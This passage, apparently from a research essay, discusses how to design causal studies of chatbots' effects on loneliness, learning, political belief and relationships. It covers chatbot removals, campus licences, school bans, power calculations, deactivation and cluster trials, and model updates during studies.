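Across events, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately, and grief language became more intense. Do and colleagues also rated every event for four risks: whether users lost something that had supported the relationship, whether the change targeted a vulnerable group, whether the company gave too little notice, and whether it failed to help users through the transition. Events that took away part of the relationship produced larger immediate changes in every measure except anxiety. A lack of practical help, such as a way to export old conversations, was also associated with worse reactions on several measures.

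The first result is partly due to how the team chose events. They included an event only if users had completely lost a companion or service, or if there was evidence that users had reacted badly. The average therefore overstates the distress that an ordinary update would cause.

The finding about relationships is less vulnerable to this problem. All eight events rated low on that risk had to meet the requirement for a bad reaction, whereas complete shutdowns did not. This should have made the two kinds of event look more alike, yet the team still found a difference. But with only 19 events and four ratings for each, one or two unusual cases could strongly affect the result.

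The people posting on a forum can also change overnight. Suppose 1,000 people each post once a day, and 5% of the posts express anxiety. A company removes a feature, and 500 people who rarely post arrive to complain with one post each, 15% of which express anxiety. The share of anxious posts rises from 5% to 8.3%, even though none of the regular posters has become more anxious. The newcomers may have been just as anxious the week before, when they were not posting.

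The software may also misinterpret posts about a removal. It classifies text by short sequences of words, so "they killed her and I can't go on with this app" could look like a sign of suicidal thoughts. Some of the distress is surely real, given how many users in interviews and surveys have described such losses as a death. But the increases measure what people wrote on a forum, not how many became ill.

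### What distress after a loss can show

Distress after a removal does not show whether the companion had been good or bad for people, as two invented users illustrate:

| Well-being out of 10 (invented) | If they had never used it | While using it | Two weeks after losing it | A year after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| User B | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

A chatbot might raise user A's well-being by 1 point and lower user B's by 1 point, and both might then drop by 1.5 points when it disappears. The data from Do and colleagues stop after 14 days, so A and B would look the same in the results. The company may still owe both users a careful ending, whether the chatbot had helped or harmed them.

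Following people for a year would help, because A would end up worse off than while using the chatbot and B would end up better off. This comparison is reliable only if people eventually return to the life they would have had if they had never used the chatbot, and some may not. Someone who let friendships lapse during two years with a companion might not get them back.

The way a company removes a chatbot can also affect users' distress. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when researchers warned them that an immersive conversation with an AI was about to end, especially if they were strongly attached. If a warning can reduce distress, the distress after a sudden removal reflects how the company handled it as well as what the chatbot meant to its users.

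Forced removals and the ChatGPT abstention trial can give different results partly because users lost access under different conditions. The trial's participants had agreed to stop, knew they could return after two weeks, and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Replika's users had no warning and no reason to expect the feature back. Their distress does not contradict the trial's finding that people became slightly less lonely.

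### Adoption dates that users choose

Studying people as they take up a companion chatbot would avoid the shock of losing one. Yuan and colleagues did this in a matched study of Reddit posts and found that adopters came to express more loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, however, users said they felt emotionally validated and could practise social situations.

The adopters chose when to start, and an invented example shows how much this could distort the result. Suppose 2% of each group's posts normally express loneliness, and a break-up raises this to 5% for several months, with or without a chatbot. Half of the adopters downloaded the app because of a break-up, while only 5% of the matched group had one at that time. After adoption, the averages are:

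*adopters: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 2% = 3.5%*

*matched group: 0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.15%*

The difference-in-differences estimate would be a 1.35 percentage point increase in expressions of loneliness, even though the chatbot's true effect in this example is zero. Checking earlier trends would not reveal the mistake, because the break-up and the download happened at about the same time. A real harm would produce the same pattern, so Yuan and colleagues' result is a reason for concern but not an estimate of companion chatbots' effect.

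When a company sets the date, this problem disappears, but researchers still need a comparison group. The three best-known removals differ in how good a group they offer:

| Event | Who was affected | Possible comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's removal of erotic role-play | People who had used it | Replika users who had not |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o | People attached to that model | ChatGPT users who preferred other models |
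| Character.AI's ban on under-18s | Users aged 17 and younger | Users who had just turned 18 |

In the first two cases, people's group depended on their own preferences, so the groups may have differed in many ways before the removal. Character.AI's age limit comes closer to a natural experiment, because a user who turned 18 in October is probably much like one who turns 18 in January. Researchers could compare how loneliness changed in these two groups between October and the following spring.

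The groups would still differ, since 18-year-olds are more likely to have just left school or moved away from home. Comparing the same ages a year earlier, when both could use Character.AI, would show how large a difference to expect without the ban. Some teenagers will also have lied about their age or moved to another chatbot, which would shrink the first stage, the ban's effect on chatbot use. Because Character.AI announced the ban weeks ahead and limited daily use before it took effect, the baseline survey would have to predate the announcement.

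## Chatbot rollouts in universities and schools

Some universities now buy chatbot licences for all their staff and students. Indiana University gave its staff access in autumn 2025 and its students in January 2026. The University of Colorado gave its staff access in March 2026 and its students in August. California State University began its rollout in 2025. These staggered dates resemble Facebook's expansion from college to college, so a similar study of chatbots and mental health seems possible.

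From January to August 2026, for example, Indiana's students had a licensed chatbot and Colorado's did not. Researchers could take the change in average loneliness at Indiana between December and April and subtract the change at Colorado. But with only two universities, they could not separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of anything else that happened at one of them that spring, such as a rise in rents. The Facebook study had data from hundreds of colleges, so a local event would have affected its results less.

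Early access for staff could also distort the baseline. Lecturers at Colorado had the chatbot about five months before their students did, and some may have used that time to rewrite assignments or recommend AI in class. Students could then have changed their habits before August.

### Students who already use chatbots

The main obstacle is that students don't need a licence to use a chatbot, whereas nobody had Facebook before it launched. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites a survey in which 84% of American upper-secondary students used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that 90% of Estonian upper-secondary students had used AI for learning by early 2024. Most students therefore have used a chatbot before they reach university.

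Suppose a licence raises the share of students who use a chatbot from 80% to 90%, and that starting to use one makes a person lonelier by 0.10 SD. If the licence changes nothing for anyone else, the average effect is:

*increase in share using × effect on each new user = 0.10 × 0.10 SD = 0.01 SD*

If take-up had been 85%, as it was for Facebook, the same effect on each new user would have produced an average effect of 0.085 SD. Detecting the smaller effect of 0.01 SD would take about 70 times as many students, and no sample size would remove bias. If loneliness at the two universities would have diverged by 0.02 SD without any chatbot, that error would be twice as large as the effect.

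The 0.01 SD would also come entirely from the tenth of students who had ignored free chatbots until their university supplied one. These students are unusual, and some may dislike AI or worry about privacy or cheating. Their experience would be a poor guide to how chatbots affect people who sought them out.

A licence can also affect students who already use a chatbot. It may give them a stronger model or remove the limits on a free account, and they may use it for longer once lecturers assume that everyone has it. Suppose these changes make each existing user lonelier by 0.02 SD (another invented number):

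*new users: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 SD*

*existing users: 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016 SD*

*total: 0.026 SD*

A researcher who attributed the total to new users would divide 0.026 by 0.10 and get 0.26 SD, more than two and a half times the true effect of starting. This would be wrong because the licence would violate the exclusion restriction, affecting loneliness in ways other than getting people to start using a chatbot. The total of 0.026 SD would still be a valid estimate of the licence's effect, which may be all a university needs to decide whether to renew. But it would mostly reflect the effect of using a better chatbot or spending more time with one.

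Measuring the first stage would be difficult too. A student who moves from a free account to the campus one looks like a new user in the university's records. Another student might use the campus account for essays and keep a private one for personal conversations, which are the most relevant to loneliness. Researchers would have to measure use across all of a student's accounts, before and after the licence begins.

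### Chinese students who chose when to start

Strömberg and colleagues dealt with prior use by starting their data in September 2022, when almost no students used generative AI. They studied a county in central China with more than a million residents. In June 2025, the local education bureau asked 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 when they had first used generative AI, and teachers told them to check the registration dates of their accounts. By then, about 80% of the students had started using it. The bureau also supplied homework records and exam scores.

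The team used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to compare students who started in each month with those who had not started by June 2025.

| Outcome | Time since starting | Effect (% of the average among students not yet using AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6–10 months | −30% (about 19 minutes) |
| Monthly closed-book exams | 6–10 months | −20% |
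| High-school entrance exam | at least 2 years | −24% |
| College entrance exam | at least 2 years | −18% |

Few students had been using AI for two years, and the average effect across all users was −7% on both entrance exams.

The most likely explanation is that students had AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users finished their assignments faster than the quickest non-users, typically with high marks. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about the same as them in exams.

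Monthly exam scores fell by 20%, or 1.4 SD, a much larger effect than those on loneliness and mood in other chatbot studies. The effect in SDs is large partly because averaging scores across seven to nine subjects reduces the spread between students. In mathematics alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 SD.

The main weakness is that students chose when to start using AI. A student who is losing interest in school may begin copying homework from a chatbot, and that student's exam scores would have fallen anyway. Strömberg and colleagues reply that users' and non-users' scores had moved together until the users started. They also found only five students whose scores fell by more than 20% in six months without AI. If disengagement were the whole explanation, there should have been more, because most disengaged students in 2022 and 2023 would not yet have had AI to turn to. This is a good argument,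 but disengagement could still account for part of the fall.

Some of the starting dates are also hard to believe. One group of students reported that they began using generative AI in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Their scores were about 25% lower by early 2023. Students who started in January 2025, with much better models, had a smaller fall over the same length of time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the fall was smaller because students and teachers had adapted to AI. The early group may have misremembered the month or counted an older homework app as AI, but neither mistake explains why their scores fell so far so soon. The group was too small to affect the main result much, but its scores are a reason to be cautious about the size of the effect.

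The same method would be less convincing for well-being. Exam averages rarely fall by 20% without AI, but a break-up can change someone's loneliness by far more than 0.10 SD and may also lead them to start using a chatbot.

### Course grades before and after ChatGPT

Two American studies compare courses instead of students, because ChatGPT became available to everyone at once in November 2022 but could do more of the graded work in some courses than in others.

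Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analysed 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a public university in Texas. Courses counted as more exposed to AI if their syllabuses, published three months before ChatGPT's release, included more writing and coding. After the release, the share of A grades in highly exposed courses rose by 13 percentage points relative to less exposed ones, an increase of about 30% on the 2022 level. Grades rose more where homework counted for more, which suggests that students were using AI to do the work. If AI had simply taught them more, grades should have risen as much in courses that relied on supervised exams. Courses with many oral presentations, which a chatbot cannot give, showed no such rise.

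Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the records of 138,386 students elsewhere in the United States and reached a different conclusion in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*. They classified courses by how much of the grade came from unsupervised work, such as essays and take-home problems. They found no robust effect on grades and could rule out an average increase of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale.

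Zumel Dumlao and colleagues' estimate depends on how long the pandemic affected grades. To use invented numbers, suppose average grades were 0.30 points higher in homework-based courses than in exam-based ones before 2020. The gap narrowed to 0.25 points during the pandemic, when exams moved online and became easier, and returned to 0.30 after ChatGPT's release. If the pandemic's effect had worn off by then, 0.30 is the right baseline and ChatGPT had no effect. If it would otherwise have persisted, 0.25 is the right baseline and ChatGPT raised grades by 0.05 points. In the actual data, they found an effect indistinguishable from zero under the first assumption and a small increase under the second.

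The studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Hausman and colleagues found that grades at an Israeli university rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put these estimates, Chirikov's and their own on a common scale. Their own were generally smaller, but most of the differences could be due to chance. Chirikov sees a threat to the usefulness of grades to employers, while Zumel Dumlao and colleagues think a change of a fraction of a grade step is still too small to make grades less useful.

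Instructors also changed their courses. They were already returning to supervised assessment after the pandemic when ChatGPT was released, which may have limited the rise in grades. Similarly, a study that begins with a licence in 2026 would measure a chatbot's effect on a campus that has had over three years to adjust.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also examined course evaluations, in part because students who ask a chatbot instead of a classmate might enjoy a subject less. Students' reports of how well they understood the material did not change significantly, and changes in their interest could not be separated from the effects of the pandemic. The questions were only about the course. Comparing essay-based and exam-based courses would not work for studying loneliness, because a student may take both kinds in the same term and loneliness is not specific to a course.

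### Access that researchers assign

In the Chinese study, the treatment was a student's own decision to start using a chatbot. A campus licence gives everyone access, including students who never wanted it, and lets them decide whether to use it. Trials can also assign access and leave use up to the participants.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed some of the students to use AI and forbade the rest. About 70% of the first group used it, and almost nobody in the second did. Students who were free to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, both times without AI. If nobody in the other group used it, the immediate complier effect is:

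*0.28 ÷ 0.70 = 0.40 SD*

This seems to contradict the Chinese results, but the two groups in the trial studied for the same amount of time, whereas Chinese students who used AI cut their homework time by almost a third. Only 9% of the trial's AI users mainly had it do the work for them. AI may help students who keep working and harm those who stop. That would also fit the finding that Chinese students who used AI but spent as long on homework as before lost little. However, those students chose how long to work, and a supervised 35-minute session is very different from two years of homework.

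Results also vary with the tool and the students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies by one researcher. In one, an AI tutor showed signs of helping struggling middle-school students with mathematics, while in the other, an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades.

The trial closest to a school rollout took place in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that Google and its partners studied 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools for eight weeks. They randomly assigned whole classrooms to use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that mostly responds with questions instead of answers, or to serve as the comparison group. Mathematics scores rose by 0.258 SD in the Gemini classrooms, where 69% of students met the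 usage target.

Randomizing classrooms usually puts students who share a screen or discuss an answer in the same group, so the estimate includes their effects on one another. Far fewer of these students had probably used a chatbot before than students in Estonia or the United States, which would make the first stage much larger than with a campus licence.

However, teachers also received training, planned lessons around Gemini and led discussions while students worked in pairs, so the gain measures the effect of the whole programme, not the chatbot alone. Students who were already better at mathematics benefited most. Ghahramani reports larger gains where teachers used Gemini in about half their lessons, but teachers decided how much to use it, so comparing those classrooms with the others would reintroduce the selection problem. The trial is weak evidence about loneliness, because using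 a chatbot with a classmate in a lesson is quite unlike talking to one alone at night.

Research in schools has concentrated on learning. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found 20 papers with strong causal evidence in their review for Stanford's SCALE Initiative, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, and concluded that these papers had largely not examined students' emotional and social development. By November, the number of causal papers had risen to 52, including five new studies of AI tools for students in American schools (SCALE Initiative, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, 2026). Three randomized trials planned for English schools in 2027 will also focus on learning (Education Endowment Foundation, *EEF launches three landmark studies*).

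### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's nationwide AI Leap programme began in August 2025 by giving upper-secondary teachers free access to the paid versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Students in grades 10 and 11 received a separate chatbot app for learning in late January 2026, after parliament changed the law to allow AI applications in formal teaching. Apolitical, a platform for public servants, reports that the pilot covered all 154 upper-secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers.

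OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the app on ChatGPT but designed it to guide students towards an answer. A student who asks for an essay about Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial chatbots for schoolwork, so the app mainly offers them a different kind of chatbot. Any effect on how students learn or feel could come from replacing ChatGPT's ready-made answers with questions, even if the number of chatbot users stays the same.

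Take-up was modest at first. By March 2026, students had activated 7,700 accounts. Just under half of these were in use each week, equivalent to fewer than one in five students in the pilot. Use also varied widely between schools. *Tehisaru* (Õpetajate Leht, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools, and reports that people at some schools did not know how to create an account. Researchers could not treat this variation as random, because a school that can't set up accounts may have other problems.

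Since every upper-secondary school joined at once, none can serve as a later-treated comparison. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that vocational schools started a year later, but their students differ from those in general schools, and their outcomes may follow different trends. The pilot also left out grade 12, whose students were about to take their final exams and leave school. Either group could serve as the comparison in a difference-in-differences study if researchers had several years of earlier data to check the trends.

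A randomized trial would be more reliable, and the University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running one. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a study of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Neither OpenAI nor Apolitical explains what the trial randomizes. Since the app is open to every student in the pilot, the trial may compare different versions of it, or earlier access with later access. It could then show which version works better, or the effect of a few extra months of access, but not how students would have fared without any chatbot.

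The researchers expected to report results later in 2026, but none appear to have come out by early December. Their announced outcomes include motivation, persistence, recall and how students plan and monitor their own learning, but not loneliness, mood or time with friends. OpenAI is helping to evaluate a product built on its own technology, so it matters that the universities can publish unfavourable results.

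AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the programme's risks, and one of the twelve the centre identified is "alienation", in which students withdraw from human interaction. Students raised similar concerns in spring 2026, when 950 of them discussed AI in 18 schools. According to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026), they most often stressed that AI cannot replace teachers and classmates. These discussions can't establish whether the app makes students more isolated, which would require a comparison group. The trial could easily test this by adding a few questions about loneliness to its existing surveys.

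### School bans as rollouts in reverse

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Miami-Dade, by contrast, has given Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026).

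These bans are rollouts in reverse, and districts without a ban are the comparison group. Because the bans affect whole classes at once, a study could detect whether students ask each other for help more often when nobody in the room has a chatbot.

A school district can ban chatbots at school, but it cannot stop students from using them at home. Suppose the average student uses one for 30 minutes a day, including five minutes at school, and everyone obeys the ban without making up the time at home. Total use falls by a sixth. The rough complier estimate from the ChatGPT trial suggests that giving up AI completely would reduce loneliness by 0.12 SD. If the effect is proportional to time, the ban would reduce loneliness by only 0.02 SD. If students do make up the time at home, the ban replaces supervised use with use alone, and its effect could be quite different.

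Los Angeles and Miami-Dade have the most sharply contrasting policies, but each district chose its own. A district may ban AI because teachers have noticed that students are struggling, so well-being there could already have been getting worse. New York allows a more promising comparison because its ban covers eighth-graders in middle school but not ninth-graders in high school. However, ninth-graders have just changed schools, which could affect their friendships far more than a chatbot would. Researchers could allow for this by checking how much the difference between the two grades changed from the previous year, and whether it changed by the same amount in cities without a ban. They would need survey answers from before September 2026, so the comparison is possible only where schools were already asking students about their well-being.

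## Designing studies of wellbeing, belief and relationships

Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people for their ChatGPT abstention trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but they found a fall in loneliness of only 0.10 SD. A trial would need nine times as many people to reliably detect the smaller effect. At that scale, a university team could run some designs for studying wellbeing, belief and relationships, but others would need a company's help.

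### How many people a trial needs

When a trial compares the averages of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each group is:

*n per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²*

Here *d* is the effect, in SDs, that researchers want to detect. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the group averages varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(2 ÷ *n*). An estimate has to be at least 1.96 × √(2 ÷ *n*) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For 80% of trials to reach significance, the true effect has to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 × √(2 ÷ *n*). Setting *d* equal to the total, 2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*), and solving for *n* gives the formula.

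| Effect to detect (SD) | People per arm | Example of an effect this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 174 | The effect Zhao and colleagues planned for |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | Two weeks without AI assistants, on loneliness |
| 0.06 | about 4,356 | Five weeks without Facebook, on mood |
| 0.01 | 156,800 | The invented campus licence that turned a tenth of students into users |

Dropout and non-compliance raise these numbers, while a survey before the trial lowers them. Suppose that giving up AI completely reduces loneliness by 0.10 SD, and that 81% of the abstaining group complies and 80% of participants finish, as in the ChatGPT trial. Imperfect compliance shrinks the measurable effect to 0.081 SD. If the correlation between people's loneliness before and after the trial is 0.7, adjusting for the first survey removes about half of the variation (0.7² = 0.49). The number to recruit for each arm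 is then:

*1,568 ÷ 0.81² ÷ 0.80 × 0.51 ≈ 1,524*

The adjustments nearly cancel out here, but planning for 0.10 SD may be too optimistic. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find less than half the original effect. Detecting 0.05 SD would take 6,272 people per arm before adjustments. The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's effects. This changes 1.96 in the formula to 2.81 and raises the number of people needed per arm to detect 0.10 SD from 1,568 to about 2,660.

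### A twelve-week deactivation trial for well-being

In the ChatGPT trial, the gap in socializing between the two groups was still widening when the two weeks ended. A better trial could last twelve weeks, with a follow-up three months later, and use four groups:

| Group | What its members give up |
|---|---|
| All AI assistants | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products, for any purpose |
| Companion chatbots only | Replika, Character.AI and similar products |
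| Emotional use only | Talking to any chatbot about feelings or relationships, or for company |
| Control | The same as one of the other groups, chosen at random, but for the first week only |

People use chatbots for different things, so having separate groups give up different uses can help identify which use causes an effect. If giving up AI assistants made people less lonely but giving up emotional conversations did not, practical use would be the more likely cause of their loneliness.

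It would be pointless to pay people to give up a companion chatbot they have never used, so researchers could sort recruits by the chatbots they already use before assigning them to groups. People who use both companion chatbots and AI assistants could go into any group, and people who use only AI assistants could go into any except the one asked to give up companion chatbots. Researchers would then have to compare that group with only the controls who also use companion chatbots, because comparing it with all the controls would bring back the selection problem.

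The emotional-use group would be the hardest to supervise, because a conversation about a break-up can take place at the same web address as one about a spreadsheet. A browser extension could classify messages on the participant's own computer and show a reminder when one seems personal, but it would miss conversations in phone apps. Researchers would also have to decide in advance whether asking for help wording a message to an ex-partner counts as emotional use. Compliance would probably be lower in this group, so it should be the largest.

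To keep dropout equal, everyone should have a similar amount left to earn at the end. In the ChatGPT trial, only the abstaining group had money left to earn, and the controls dropped out more. Paying every group the same large amount for the final survey would reduce this problem. Researchers could also randomly offer some recruits $40 a week and others $100. The higher offer would bring in people who are more attached to their chatbots, and researchers could then compare abstainers with controls among people who would have refused the lower offer.

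With about 1,568 people in each group, the trial could show whether each kind of abstention is better than usual use, but not which kind is best. If giving up all AI assistants reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD and giving up emotional use reduced it by 0.05 SD, detecting the difference between them would again require 6,272 people per group. At $40 a week for twelve weeks, paying 1,568 abstainers would cost about $750,000, and paying 6,272 would cost about $3 million. Researchers with a smaller budget would do better to drop a group than to shrink all of them.

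### Information before an election

A study of belief must account for AI built into other software. Someone who gives up ChatGPT before an election will still see AI-written answers at the top of Google's results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a Chrome extension that deletes these answers and moves the other results up to fill the space. In their two-week trial of 1,065 Americans, each person had a 36% chance of losing the AI answers and a 36% chance of seeing Google as usual.

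Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. People clicked on 0.61 ordinary results per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it was visible. They searched just as often and were equally satisfied with the results. Participants generally did not realise what the experiment had changed, so they had little opportunity to adjust their answers to suit the researchers, unlike people in a trial that asks them to give up a chatbot.

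The other participants were switched to AI Mode, a version of Google in which people converse with a chatbot. Many dropped out or installed other extensions to get around the change. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) had a similar problem. Its pilot sent participants to DuckDuckGo Lite, a search engine without AI summaries, but participants left it to use Google. The study then used the tab of Google Search that lists only web pages. When participants can get around a change this easily, removing one part of a familiar product seems to work better than replacing the product.

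An election trial could combine Agarwal and Sen's extension with a block on AI assistants. For the six weeks before the vote, researchers would randomly hide or show search summaries and, separately, block or allow assistants. This factorial design has four groups and uses every participant to estimate both effects. Researchers would compare the two groups without assistants with the two that have them, then do the same for summaries. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD, about the size of Facebook's effect on news knowledge, would take 784 people in each group, or 3,136 in total. Detecting whether the two effects depend on each other would take four times as many people if the effect of losing assistants were 0.10 SD larger for people who had also lost summaries.

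Researchers could measure three kinds of outcome:

- **Knowledge.** The quiz should cover events that happen during the six weeks, mixed with invented events and false claims. The questions need short time limits, or people who still have a chatbot could ask it for the answers.
- **Attitudes.** These include views on issues, the strength of those views, and feelings about the other party. *Search or Chat?* (2026), an experiment that randomly gave people a search engine or a chatbot to learn about debated topics, also tested how far people expanded their arguments and how critically they reasoned.
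- **Sources consulted.** The extension can record which websites people visit, so researchers need not rely on memory. If people without AI read more newspapers but know no more, the records would show that the treatment changed behaviour and that the extra reading did not help.

The extension works only in Chrome on a computer, so participants could still see summaries on their phones. Recruiting people who do most of their searching on a computer would give a stronger first stage, but such people may be older or more likely to work in offices than other voters.

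Researchers can also vary a chatbot instead of removing it. Velez and colleagues built an assistant for their persuasion experiment, and a similar one could include links to news sources in its answers to only half of its users. Adding a randomly chosen group with no assistant would show how having one affects political beliefs.

### Couples, friends and dormitories

A chatbot may affect people who never use it, such as a husband whose wife now asks ChatGPT for advice instead of him. Trials of scattered individuals miss these spillovers because researchers survey only the people they randomly assign.

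*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a medical trial that randomized both physicians and patients. Researchers randomly chose 117 of 179 physicians to have some patients with access to an AI chatbot, then randomly chose which of those physicians' patients got it. The other 62 physicians had no patients with access. This design lets researchers check whether the chatbot changed how physicians treated all their patients, by comparing patients without access across the two groups of physicians. Comparing only patients of the same physician would miss such a change.

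A trial of couples could use the same idea. Researchers would recruit both partners and randomly assign each couple to have neither partner give up AI assistants, one partner (chosen at random), or both. Suppose the results were as follows:

| Average relationship satisfaction out of 10 (invented) | Partner who gives up AI | Partner who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither gives up AI | – | 7.00 |
| One gives up AI | 7.10 | 7.15 |
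| Both give up AI | 7.30 | – |

When one partner gives up AI, that person's satisfaction rises by 0.10 points and the other's by 0.15. When both give it up, each gains 0.30 points, 0.05 more than the sum of those two effects. The trial therefore estimates the effects of own use and peer use separately, along with their interaction, which the Facebook trials could not do.

Surveying the partner who has not given anything up also reduces bias from expectations. People paid to abstain may report better relationships because they expect to, but their partners have less reason to do so. Researchers should also ask both partners how often the other came to them for help or advice that week. The answers would be the most direct test of whether people ask a person when they can't ask a chatbot. Couples who separate must stay in the study, because excluding them would remove the people whose relationships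 changed most.

Groups of friends are harder to randomize because they overlap. If Anna's friends give up AI and Ben's do not, someone who is friends with both Anna and Ben belongs to both groups. Dormitories have clearer boundaries, and researchers can assign a whole building at once.

However, people in the same building tend to resemble one another, so each extra resident adds less information than a stranger would. The sample size from the formula has to be multiplied by the design effect:

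*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people surveyed in each cluster, such as a dormitory or a couple, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. The values of *ρ* below are invented, and the effect to detect is 0.10 SD.

| Unit assigned | *m* | *ρ* | Design effect | People per arm | Units per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1 | – | 1.00 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
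| Couples | 2 | 0.30 | 1.30 | about 2,040 | about 1,020 |
| Dormitories, 50 surveyed | 50 | 0.02 | 1.98 | about 3,100 | about 62 |
| Dormitories, 100 surveyed | 100 | 0.02 | 2.98 | about 4,670 | about 47 |

Each additional resident surveyed in a dormitory adds less information. Even with unlimited residents in each building, the trial would need at least 32 dormitories per arm (1,568 × 0.02, rounded up), so it would probably have to include several universities. Researchers sometimes leave out the adjustment for clustering. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* reviewed 85 reports of trials that assigned whole clusters, of which 71 gave a sample-size calculation but only 59 allowed for clustering.

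### Sites that get access in random order

Those 85 reports used the stepped-wedge design, a staggered rollout in which researchers randomize the order in which sites receive the product. Brown and Lilford (2006) explain in *The stepped wedge trial design* that every site has the product by the end, and that the design is useful when an organisation cannot deliver it everywhere at once. A health service introducing a chatbot in its clinics might be in this position, as might a school system in a region where few students have used one.

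Suppose researchers randomly divide schools into three groups. In this invented example, the bold figures are from terms when the school had a chatbot:

| Average loneliness | Term 1 | Term 2 (exams) | Term 3 | Term 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | **43** | **42** | **43** |
| Group B | 40 | 42 | **41** | **43** |
| Group C | 40 | 42 | 40 | **42** |

*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* distinguishes "horizontal" comparisons, which follow the same site before and after it gets the product, from "vertical" ones, which compare sites in the same period. A horizontal comparison of group A's first two terms suggests the chatbot raised loneliness by 3 points. But exams raised loneliness by 2 points everywhere, and the vertical comparison with groups B and C gives the true effect of 1 point. Vertical comparisons do not depend on parallel trends, as the Facebook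 study did, because the rollout order is random. The groups differ only by chance, although these differences can be large with only a handful of schools.

In term 3, group A is 2 points lonelier than group C and group B is 1 point lonelier than group C, so the effect grows with exposure. Term 4 can't be used for vertical comparisons because no schools are still waiting to start.

The *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* advises that sites should ideally not know when their turn is coming, but notes that they may need time to prepare. With chatbots, advance notice could harm the study more than usual, because students who hear that access is coming can open a free account. A staggered rollout works poorly where most students already use a chatbot, since giving them access changes little.

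### Models that change during a study

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot partway through a study, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials of how AI affects human performance. The team sorted the difficulties they described into nine kinds and rated only one as specific to language models, with little or no precedent in earlier trials: keeping the treatment the same throughout the study. METR (2026) reports that four new frontier models came out during a trial of AI in biology.

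In a twelve-week deactivation trial, the controls would therefore use several models. Suppose a company replaces its model after three weeks, and that having the old model makes people lonelier by 0.05 SD and having the new one by 0.15 SD. If the effects simply average over time, the trial would find:

*(3 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.15) ÷ 12 = 0.125 SD*

This is a valid estimate of what people would have gained by giving up AI in those twelve weeks, but it does not estimate the effect of either model. The gain could be different over the next twelve weeks.

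Both the guidelines and Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest keeping the same version of the model throughout a trial. Researchers can do this if they run the chatbot themselves, as Kirk and colleagues did when they varied how warm it was. A fixed model suits short trials of how a particular feature works. In a long trial of everyday use, participants may switch to a free alternative once the fixed model falls behind. A deactivation trial of commercial products should instead record every update and recruit people in several waves, so that each wave encounters a new model at a different point in the trial.

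A stepped-wedge trial can help separate the effect of a new model from the effect of longer use. In the example of the three groups of schools, suppose the company introduces a new model between terms 2 and 3. Group A's effect grows from 1 to 2 points, which could be due to the new model or to a second term of exposure. Group B starts with the new model, and its first-term effect is 1 point, the same as group A's was with the old model. This suggests that the new model did not cause the growth, unless its effect appears only in people who are used to the old one.

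The companies could measure the effect of an update more directly by leaving a random group of users on the old model for a few weeks.

### Subscriptions and training as encouragement

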